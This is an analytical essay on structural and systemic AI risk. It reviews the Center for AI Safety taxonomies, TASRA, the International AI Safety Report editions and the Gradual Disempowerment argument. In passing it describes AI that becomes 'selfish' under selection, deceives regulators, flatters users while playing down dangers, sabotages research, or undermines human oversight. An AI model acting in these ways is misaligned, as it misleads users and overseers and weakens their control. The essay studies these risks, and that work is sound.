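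An agreement among competitors could still reduce the pressure to cut corners. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test their models, any penalty worth more than 1 unit makes testing the better choice, and damage to a company's reputation could be that large. But its reputation suffers only if outsiders learn that it skipped its tests. Under the agreement, the auditors report to the company's own board, so its rivals and customers might not find out.

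The pressure to release models on schedule appears to be real. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, that new models were inadequately monitored during testing. Managers reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. An external auditor might notice such a problem, but the board would then have to decide whether fixing it was worth a delay.

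On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order gives the new term the old term's existing legal definition, and according to Görgen it does not mention risk.

Federal policy on frontier AI in December 2026 therefore relies heavily on voluntary promises, along with the decisions ARI describes, which block individual models without explanation. The binding duties on developers come from state laws.

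None of the agreement's four steps concerns jobs or competition. General labour and competition laws still apply, but the 2025 memoranda contain no replacement for Biden's instructions on displaced workers. They address competition mainly through the purchasing policy in M-25-22, which can influence companies that want federal contracts but does not help people whose private employers replace them with AI.

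## Race and organizational risks in the Center for AI Safety's taxonomies

While governments wrote rules for individual models, some technical AI safety researchers kept writing about competition, institutions and badly run organisations, though they rarely called the subject structural risk. The best examples are three papers that Dan Hendrycks wrote with colleagues between 2021 and 2023. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and directs it. None of the papers cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article. Their similar ideas come mainly from safety engineering, the study of how to run dangerous systems such as aircraft and chemical plants without disasters.

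### Systemic safety

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided safety research on machine learning (ML) into four problems:

- robustness, or making models withstand attacks and unusual events;
- monitoring, or detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour;
- alignment, or giving models goals that match human values;
- systemic safety, or using ML to reduce dangers in the setting around AI systems.

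They compared these to ways of preventing falls on a wet floor. Monitoring is like a warning sign that keeps people away from the hazard, and systemic safety is like a fan that changes the surroundings by drying the floor.

The paper gives two main examples of systemic safety. One is cyberdefence, because even a well-behaved model is dangerous if attackers can steal it or take over the computer it runs on. ML could help by detecting intruders and repairing insecure code. The other is better decision-making by governments and military commanders. Nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings between governments still nearly led to disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed software to forecast events and identify considerations that leaders have missed.

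The paper describes a structural problem but proposes a technical remedy. A forecasting tool might help a president recognise a false alarm, but it would not make the country's missile launchers harder to find. The paper accepts this limit. It calls policy work integral to safety, cites Dafoe's 2018 agenda for it, and concentrates on ML because most of its readers were technical researchers. It made this division between technical and policy work explicit two years before the main proposals for frontier regulation.

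The paper also attributes the unsafe design of the 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people, to Boeing's haste to keep up with its competitors. It expresses the hope that early research would make safety cheaper and so reduce the pressure to take shortcuts. In the earlier example of two companies, each gained 1 unit by skipping its tests. If better methods made testing cheaper by more than 1 unit, both would test even without a fine. Technical research can therefore weaken a structural cause, but only if it lowers the cost of safety enough.

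Later papers used the term "systemic safety" in different ways. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) kept the broad meaning, the safety of the larger context in which people use a system. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) discusses it mainly as trustworthy software and secure computing environments, which leaves out government decisions.

### Indirect causes of accidents

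*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) criticises the search for a single "root cause" of a failure. It draws on Nancy Leveson, an engineer who treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers and regulators. In such a system, causes can form loops or act at a distance, so an investigator who works backwards from the failure may miss the most important ones. The paper's list of indirect causes includes safety culture, the cost of safety features, the size of safety teams, and pressure from competitors.

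This closely resembles the first two steps of the 2019 argument, that analysts focus too much on the last cause and overlook earlier places to intervene. It does not include the third step, that changing one agent's behaviour often leaves the risk almost the same, so an engineer could accept everything in the paper and still try to fix one company at a time.

One part of the paper, a questionnaire for researchers about their own safety methods, does consider what competitors would do. It asks whether a method reduces a model's abilities or economic value. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that companies may not adopt such a method without firm regulation. The paper also adds cooperative AI to systemic safety. In rough ratings of 12 research problems, it scores cooperative AI highest for importance and neglect but lowest for tractability. Cyberdefence scores lower for importance but highest for tractability.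 A researcher who wanted quick results would choose cyberdefence, which may help to explain why the term "systemic safety" later narrowed.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) raises a more general problem with this approach. A field that defines itself as safety engineering would exclude the many projects that aim to prevent harm from AI without using engineering methods. A study of how to negotiate a treaty on military AI, for example, might reduce risk more than a better intrusion detector would.

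### Four sources of catastrophe

The Center published its best-known classification in June 2023, a month before Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules for frontier models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) named four sources of risk and described the cause of each in a word or two. The table compares the four sources with the older terms.

| Source of risk | Cause, in the paper's terms | Closest older term | Where the match is loose |
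|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Misuse | Includes governments and companies that use AI to entrench their power |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Structural risk | Includes accidents that a race makes more likely |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Accident risk | Looks for causes in management as well as software |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Accident risk | The AI may be pursuing its own goals competently |

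The Center used the word "structural" and gave the idea a prominent place. Hendrycks and colleagues thought an existential catastrophe would most probably happen because countries and companies had failed to cooperate to end their races, though they gave no estimate. Their view counts against the claim that concern about structure had disappeared from technical AI safety by 2023.

### How a race creates danger

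In the military part of the race, AI speeds up fighting until people can't keep up, so commanders hand more decisions to machines. Autonomous weapons also make it politically easier to start a war because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. AI could help hackers hide their identity, which might lead a victim to retaliate against the wrong country.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a leader who might accept a 10% chance of human extinction from a new weapon if refusing to build it meant a 99% chance of losing a war. If the weapon removed all risk of defeat, building it would be the better choice for any leader who considered defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 ÷ 0.99). But the rival can reason the same way. If both sides build the weapon and their risks are independent, the chance of extinction rises to 19% (1 − 0.9²), and neither side gains an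 advantage.

The paper's main evidence about companies is historical. Ford planned to design and manufacture the Pinto in only 25 months to compete with imported cars, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode when the car was hit from behind. In an internal email about AI, a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Companies also face pressure to replace workers with AI because competitors that do so will have lower costs.

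The paper chose these cases because they ended badly, so they show that competition can lead to dangerous shortcuts, but not how often it does. Airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying is very safe, partly because every airline must follow the same safety rules. That supports the paper's main remedy, regulation that holds all developers to a common standard. The paper also recommends international agreements and, if necessary, public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

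### The evolutionary argument

The third and most speculative part of the race section summarises an argument from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their characteristics and multiply at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers make many different models, base new ones on the most successful, and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" AI, which gains influence at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. For instance, an AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it.

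In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that there is less reason to expect selfish results the more that intelligent people direct it. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry suggests that AI development is more like dog breeding, in which people selected friendly and obedient animals. He thinks this would probably hold even in a highly competitive race, since customers want helpful products. He still takes the evolutionary danger seriously. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and finds it strange that other arguments about dangerous AI neglect it.

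The comparison with dogs is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but it is weaker when buyers cannot see the trait that matters. A dog owner soon notices a bite, but a company may not notice that its AI deceives regulators, and may profit from the deception. Breeders have also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked how they looked. The reply therefore depends on how well people can inspect AI systems and whether bad traits harm them. The rest of the race section does not depend on the evolutionary argument, since a company can cut its testing whether or not its models are evolving.

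### Accidents inside organisations

The section on organizational risks begins with disasters that happened under little competitive pressure. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely ended. The Soviet state ran both the Chernobyl reactor and the laboratory in Sverdlovsk that accidentally released anthrax in 1979, killing at least 66 people.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain such events with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems because nobody can foresee every way the parts will interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag hid the lights that would have shown operators an important valve was closed. AI has already had small accidents of this kind. OpenAI researchers once accidentally reversed a sign in their code, and a model they were training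 to be helpful produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight.

Since organisations cannot prevent every accident, the paper wants them to stop small ones from becoming catastrophes. It points to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, whose staff study near misses and report mistakes freely. For AI companies it recommends:

- a chief risk officer, and internal auditors who report to the board;
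- outside red teams to look for dangers, and also evidence from the company itself, before training begins, that its plans are safe;
- gradual releases, so that the company can fix faults before many people use the model;
- at least 30% of research scientists working on safety;
- several different layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses.

An obvious objection to the term "organizational risk" is that it places the fault inside one company and so hides the pressure on all of them. The paper's own examples give this some support. According to the paper, NASA's culture had put keeping up the pace of launches ahead of safety, so there was pressure to hurry even without a foreign rival.

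Competitive pressure can weaken all of a company's safeguards at once. If a company has four independent safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous faults, one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. If a rival's launch makes the company rush everything, and each safeguard now misses 30%, 81 in 10,000 get through. A better safety culture would help the staff resist the rush, but it would not remove the competitive pressure behind it.

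### A company that skips its tests

The categories are easier to judge with an example. Suppose a company plans six weeks of safety tests but releases its model after one week when it learns that a rival is about to launch. A criminal then uses the model to break into a bank.

Three of the Center's four categories apply. The company cut the tests because of the race, nobody inside could prevent it because of organizational weakness, and the burglary was malicious use. If the model had broken into the bank on its own, "rogue AI" would replace "malicious use" and the other two would still apply. Because the categories name causes that can combine in one event, they can't be used to work out what share of AI risk is structural.

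Hendrycks and colleagues recognise such combinations, and note that a race can weaken a company's security and so help criminals obtain its models. But the race is easy to overlook in one of their stories, which they title "Weak Safety Culture". A chief risk officer warns against training a new model, colleagues answer that their competitors have done much less about safety, and the officer gives in. Giving the officer a veto would solve the problem if this company were unusually careless, but a testing rule for all companies would do more if its competitors were under the same pressure.

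### Accountability in TASRA

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, published a different classification in the same month. It covers harm to a whole society and sorts cases by asking who is accountable and what they intended:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did its creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
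3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, the result was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, they showed willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponization from criminal weaponization.

Diffusion of responsibility is the structural type, and Critch and Russell cite the 2019 article when they introduce it. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and briefly erased more than $1 trillion in US stock market value. Their main fictional example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other because people are too slow. Each company is trying to compete, but together they use up resources that people need to survive.

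TASRA classifies the case of the skipped tests differently. If the effects were large enough to count as societal, the company would be clearly accountable and would have expected a major impact. The case would then count as willful indifference if the company knew that releasing the model was risky, and as "worse than expected" if it didn't. TASRA is therefore better than the Center's categories at assigning blame, and it comes close to capturing the recklessness that Krueger thought the older terms concealed. But none of its questions is about the rival, so once one company is accountable, the race that influenced it doesn't affect the classification.

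Critch and Russell's policy advice is more structural than their questions. They wrote that auditing individual companies would not be enough, and that some institution would eventually have to monitor how AI systems interact worldwide. They also suggested that heavy use of computing power could trigger oversight. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later noted that TASRA does not explicitly consider the death of all humans, or address how many people were involved in causing a catastrophe.

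### From the extinction statement to deterrence

In May 2023 the Center released its most influential publication, a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and executives signed it. The statement mentioned none of the categories in the Center's taxonomies, nor any other cause of the risk, which probably made it easier for the heads of competing companies to sign. It also gave governments no reason to think about races rather than dangerous models.

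The Center's advocacy arm then helped sponsor SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that preceded SB 53. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Safety plans and audits address organizational risks, and requiring them of every large developer would also have reduced the competitive advantage of skipping them. The Center could therefore support regulating individual models while regarding races as the greater danger.

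In March 2025, Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI published *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose main subject was again the race between countries. They argued that a country trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, strikes on data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They also recommended keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips domestically.

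Deterrence of this kind is intended to reduce the incentive to race without a treaty, since a country gains little from rushing if it expects to lose its data centres. But it would be hard to achieve, because governments would have to agree on which projects justified an attack and know how advanced a rival's AI was, even though they cannot easily inspect software from outside. Unlike a stable nuclear balance, the plan depends on a credible threat to strike first, at least against data centres, so a government that overestimated its rival's progress could start the war the plan was meant to prevent.

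## Systemic risks in the International AI Safety Report

Governments have also commissioned a classification of AI risks. In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report.

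The *International AI Safety Report* summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can manage them. It recommends no policies. The UK government helps to run the project, but the writers have full discretion over the content. Countries and international organisations each nominate an expert to advise the writers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote in their announcement of the 2026 edition that 29 countries had done so, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. The United States nominated an expert for the first two editions but not for the latest.

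### The three editions

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The second update covered technical safeguards and risk management (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

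All three editions of the International AI Safety Report divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks from AI's wide adoption, but the EU uses the term differently. The page shares in the table are based on the contents lists and count only the pages on these three categories.

| Edition | Experts | Systemic risks | Share of risk pages | Where competitive pressure appears |
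|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | Labour markets; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | 41% (9 of 22) | Societal factors that contribute to many risks |
| First, January 2025 | 96 | The same six | 45% (39 of 87) | Societal difficulties in managing risk |
| Second, February 2026 | More than 100 | Labour markets; human autonomy | 24% (12 of 51) | Market failures that make risk harder to manage |

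The section on systemic risks shrank from 39 pages to 12 between the two full editions, while the section on malicious use stayed at 26. Page counts are a rough measure, partly because some of the material moved to another chapter, but a cut of more than two-thirds is a real change of emphasis.

### Why the list became shorter

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They thought a careful review of the evidence would be most useful where uncertainty was greatest. The subjects they dropped include bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They say they wanted to complement other assessments of AI's broader effects, including one by a new UN scientific panel.

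That panel published a preliminary report in July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven areas the report covers, which include economic effects, the environment, human rights, information and democracy. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The report is better evidence for a division of labour than OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, because Bengio and colleagues had said they expected the panel to cover the remaining subjects.

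The stated reason applies less clearly to the global divide and market concentration, which also no longer have their own sections. Bengio and colleagues still address part of market concentration in the chapter on risk management, where they warn that a fault in one widely used model could spread to every application built on it. Bengio's interim report had given the example of several banks that destabilise a market because they rely on the same model and make the same choices. This could happen even if the model gave each bank sensible advice.

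### Labour markets

Labour market disruption is the only systemic risk in all three editions. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, because it can technically perform or complement some of their tasks. The interim report gave the same percentages in 2024, although models had improved greatly by 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how the risk is changing. They also do not separate the workers AI would replace from those it would help.

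The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% about six months later. Most experiments in real workplaces find that AI raises productivity by 15% to 30%, and controlled studies usually find gains of 20% to 60%.

Software that makes workers more productive can create or destroy jobs, depending partly on demand for what they produce. If 100 workers each become 25% more productive, their employer needs only 80 of them to produce the same amount, and has work for all 100 only if it can sell 25% more.

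So far, studies of Denmark and the United States have found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies have found losses in particular groups:

- Four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.
- Demand for freelance translation and writing fell sharply, while demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.
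- In the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell among younger workers but held steady or rose among older ones.
- British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior jobs.

These results are compatible with the national ones. If an occupation with 200 junior and 800 senior workers loses 20 juniors and gains 20 seniors, junior employment falls by 10% but total employment does not change. The studies don't establish whether AI caused the losses, since most of them measure a job's exposure to AI rather than who uses it.

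Economists disagree much more about the future. Some expect modest effects because they think new work will replace what AI takes over, as happened with earlier technologies. According to the interim report, more than 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. Others argue that wages and employment could fall sharply if AI outperforms people at nearly every task. They disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people, and whether enough new tasks will appear that still need them.

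The 2024 interim report called a dramatic fall in the demand for labour a "relatively fringe" scenario among economists. The labour markets section of the 2026 report drops that label and presents the scenario as one side of a disagreement. The 2026 report's evidence stops in December 2025, so it provides little information about the effects of the much more capable AI agents that companies have released since.

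Bengio and colleagues note that tests of AI on realistic work tasks can indicate which occupations it will affect, but may not reliably predict effects on jobs or wages. They suggest collecting data on employment after companies adopt AI. Model evaluation is limited here because the missing information is about employers and customers.

### Human autonomy

The 2026 report adds one item, human autonomy, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. They mainly worry that people who rely on AI may lose skills, trust its output too readily or become emotionally dependent on it.

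Limited evidence suggests that using AI may weaken people's skills. In one study, after three months of working with AI, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In another study, of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. The second study shows only an association, and people who already dislike demanding mental work may use AI more.

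A randomised experiment with 2,784 participants provides stronger evidence of excessive trust. Participants labelled data using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a mistake when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Telling people to check the output may therefore achieve little if checking takes time.

Emotional dependence on chatbots seems to affect a small share of users but a large number of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about one million people. Some studies associate heavy use of AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversation, with greater loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect.

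Most of this research is about individuals, and it does not show that their difficulties add up to a risk for society. Bengio and colleagues suggest this could happen if people who get worse at making decisions also get worse at supervising AI in critical sectors, which may leave institutions less accountable. For example, a hospital whose doctors have lost a skill can ask another hospital for a second opinion, but this does not help if every hospital relies on the same software. Bengio and colleagues call such wider effects "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack ways to measure them.

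The same mechanism appears in a footnote to the 2026 edition's section on loss of control, which concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine human oversight. The footnote sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI for important decisions, and refers readers to the section on autonomy, which only partly covers similar scenarios. The edition mentions gradual loss of human influence, but treats it mostly as a matter of individual skills and habits. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, was one of the edition's writers.

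### How closely the categories match those of 2019

Malicious use corresponds to misuse risk, and malfunctions correspond to accident risk. Systemic risks resemble structural risk because they come from many people's decisions to adopt AI and may occur even when every system works as intended. Bengio's 2025 report described them as going beyond the risks that individual models' capabilities pose directly.

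The third step of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, that changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the risk almost the same, is a stricter test. Four of the six items in the 2025 list pass it fairly well. If a single company refused to replace its workers or build another data centre, national employment and global energy use would change little. The same is true of the global divide and dependence on a few suppliers.

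Privacy and copyright fit less well. A developer that removes medical records from its training data prevents its model from leaking them, whatever its competitors do. The 2025 category was therefore partly a place for harms that did not belong under the other two headings. The 2026 edition removed privacy and copyright, along with three of the four risks that fit better.

### Competition and military AI

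The report's systemic risk category covers AI's effects on society, but the structural perspective also includes the pressures that lead people to build or use AI dangerously. All three editions discuss these pressures outside the systemic category. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list the races between developers and between countries, as well as externalities under market failures.

The interim report distinguished a risk from a risk factor, which is a condition that makes one or more risks more likely or more severe. Competition can increase the chance of an accident, a theft or a badly managed wave of layoffs, so it makes sense to treat it as a cause of all three. Clarke and Whittlestone's view of structure as a perspective on other risks implies the same.

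But the arrangement affects how much evidence readers get. The 2026 sections on labour markets and autonomy review experiments, identify gaps in the research and discuss possible remedies. Competition between developers and between countries gets two paragraphs under its own heading, and they do not estimate how much testing companies skip because of their rivals. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of how well these work over time is limited.

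Bengio has since emphasized competition more when speaking for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race to make those products more powerful.

The largest omission is military AI, even though nuclear deterrence was one of the clearest examples of structural risk in 2019. The 2024 and 2025 editions excluded military AI on the grounds that other forums covered the military uses of narrow AI, meaning AI built for a specific task. The 2026 edition covers biological and chemical weapons but has no section on military or nuclear risk. The exclusion of narrow AI could explain why the report leaves out software that tracks missile launchers, but not why it leaves out general-purpose language models that advise leaders in a crisis.

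### The UK's discussion paper of October 2023

The British government had already discussed several structural risks before the Bletchley summit. Its discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), which Bengio and other experts reviewed, grouped risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms it listed were a worsening information environment, disruption to labour markets, and bias.

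The paper also described a possible "race to the bottom" among developers and compared its externalities to those of carbon emissions. Like the later editions, it treated competition as a factor in many risks.

The UK Government's section on loss of control was more structural than the corresponding section of the 2026 report. It gave equal weight to two routes, one in which AI systems actively seek influence and another in which people hand over control because of economic and geopolitical incentives. In the second, organisations adopt AI because it is cheaper or more effective, and production comes to depend on it. Taking back control then becomes more expensive, and may be difficult even if many people can see what is happening. Bengio and colleagues moved most of this second route out of their section on loss of control.

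In 2023 the UK Government distinguished deliberate disinformation, which it listed under misuse, from a general decline in trust and in the quality of information, which could happen without malice. The later editions have sections on deliberate manipulation but no longer list the general decline as a separate systemic risk. The 2026 edition covers it in a short passage in the section on autonomy.

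This history makes "partial return" a misleading description. Coverage of structural risk is partial, because competition is outside the systemic category and military AI is almost entirely absent. But "return" is the wrong word, because structural concerns were present in the British paper at the height of interest in frontier models and took up a large part of the first two editions. The systemic category then shrank in 2026, when a return should have expanded it. Human autonomy is a real addition, and the UN panel may make up for some of the cuts, but neither gives the race between developers the detailed review that labour markets receive.

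## Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about the slow loss of human influence, a minor theme of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. If AI removes that need, people could permanently lose their influence over all three, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. A conference version is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

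### The argument step by step

The argument has six steps:

1. People influence institutions explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need human workers, officials, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Companies and governments that keep using people will lose ground to rivals that replace them.
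4. As institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions drift away from what people want.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
6. People may eventually be unable to reverse the process, or even to secure the resources they need to survive.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it. Suppose a state raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on labour. A year-long strike by a quarter of the workforce would cost it 20 units. If AI does most of the work and taxes on labour raise only 10 units, the same strike would cost 2.5. If concessions worth 5 units would end the strike, the government has good reason to make them in the first case but not in the second.

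Workers can lose this leverage without becoming poorer. If they still pay 80 units in tax but taxes on AI companies raise the total to 800, the strike still costs 20 units, but that is now 2.5% of revenue instead of 20%. The example leaves out other reasons to listen to workers, such as their votes and the services that stop when they strike, but AI could run many of those services too.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals. Humanity can therefore lose control gradually, without anyone choosing it, through many local decisions to delegate work to AI, each of which may be sensible for the person or company making it.

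### The economy, culture and the state

In the past, new tasks have replaced lost work, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may learn the new tasks too. A company in which managers approve every decision would then be slower and more expensive than a fully automated competitor. As wages fell, workers would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

In culture, AI can write articles, make videos and act as a companion. It could also change which ideas survive. In the past, a culture that badly harmed its own members tended to shrink, because it lost the workers, soldiers and parents it depended on. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. If AI does a society's work, harmful ideas could spread without this check. The AI researcher Tom Davidson, who rejects much of the argument in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*,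 agrees that its loss makes cultural change more dangerous.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on their willingness to obey, but automated forces might never refuse. AI could also draft laws and advise the politicians who pass them, until few people understood how the law worked.

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of states with little incentive to look after their people. The comparison offers some support, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was a stable democracy before it found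 oil and has remained one as a major exporter. Strong institutions can evidently survive a new source of revenue, at least while the state still needs workers.

Losses in one domain could make it harder to recover in the others. For example, if voters asked the state to protect jobs, companies that profit from automation could lobby against the protection and pay for media that take their side. A state that depends on those companies' taxes would have little reason to refuse them.

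### Earlier versions of the argument

Several writers had already described slow catastrophes. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* traces the idea to *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined humanity "going out with a whimper". In his story, AI pursues measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people really want, such as fewer crimes.

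In 2021 Andrew Critch, who later co-wrote TASRA, described "agent-agnostic processes", which continue in much the same way whoever takes part in them. For example, removing one reckless company from a competitive market achieves little if another takes its place. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly argue that changing one agent's behaviour often leaves the risk almost the same.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario combines manipulation, weaker security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms gradually erode society's resilience until a chain of events causes society to collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) groups this scenario with the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they end differently, because in *Gradual Disempowerment* institutions could keep working efficiently after they had stopped serving people.

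*Gradual Disempowerment* goes beyond the structural perspective of 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly discussed how incentives make harms such as accidents and wars more likely, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to humanity's permanent disempowerment or extinction. They also identify a specific mechanism, in which institutions stop depending on people. The mechanism is the more original contribution, because Dafoe's 2018 agenda had already listed the slow erosion of values through competition as a catastrophic risk.

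### Ownership and votes

Davidson objects that people can have an income without working. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, competition may push their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. States could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

A made-up example shows what this objection leaves open. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, 60 as wages and 40 as returns on capital. The poorer 90% of the population receive 45 of the wages and 8 of the returns, or 53 in total. AI then does all the work, output triples, and ownership of capital stays the same. All 300 units are now returns on capital, and the poorer 90% still receive a fifth of those returns, or 60. They are slightly richer, but their share of income has fallen from 53% to 20%, and no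 employer needs their work.

They would also depend more heavily on the state. A woman who loses her savings today can look for a job, but in such an economy she would have no wage to fall back on if the government failed to protect her shares. Davidson accepts that wealth would probably become much more concentrated, and denies only that people as a whole would lose economic power to AI.

People would presumably keep their votes as well. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support because so many of them vote. This is a good reason to doubt that influence depends entirely on work. But elections protect pensioners only if officials, judges and soldiers respect the results, and AI might take over their jobs too.

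### Aligned AI as a safeguard

If AI systems reliably did what people intended, they could warn their users about a loss of influence and help them prevent it. Davidson thinks this would protect at least the leaders of the dominant countries and AI companies. There are only dozens of them, they would have truthful advisers far more capable than any human, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* likewise argued that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve the problem.

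Whether aligned AI would prevent disempowerment depends on whom the AI serves. A tax office's AI may faithfully pursue the office's targets without representing taxpayers, or even the minister in charge. Defenders of the disempowerment argument compare such a minister to the British monarch. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what it collects. The comparison is weak in one respect, because monarchs lost that power through open conflict, in which Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II.

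Obedient AI would also carry out choices that damage people's long-term interests. For example, the head of a company might accept an arrangement that brings decades of wealth and then leaves the company to its AI. Leaders who agree that they should all slow down may still disagree about who should give up what, and good advice does not settle the disagreement.

Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". If it means that an AI does what its developer or user wants, competition among developers and users continues and may become fiercer. If it means that AI protects the considered interests of humanity as a whole, the definition itself rules out gradual disempowerment.

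Davidson also offers a version of the argument that he finds more convincing. In it, about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs sell AI that does not seek power but flatters its users and plays down long-term dangers. Customers prefer it to more truthful AI, and people who refuse to use it lose ground. The AI would have to stay slightly misaligned for years. Davidson doubts that it would, because millions of AIs doing research more than 100 times faster than people would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

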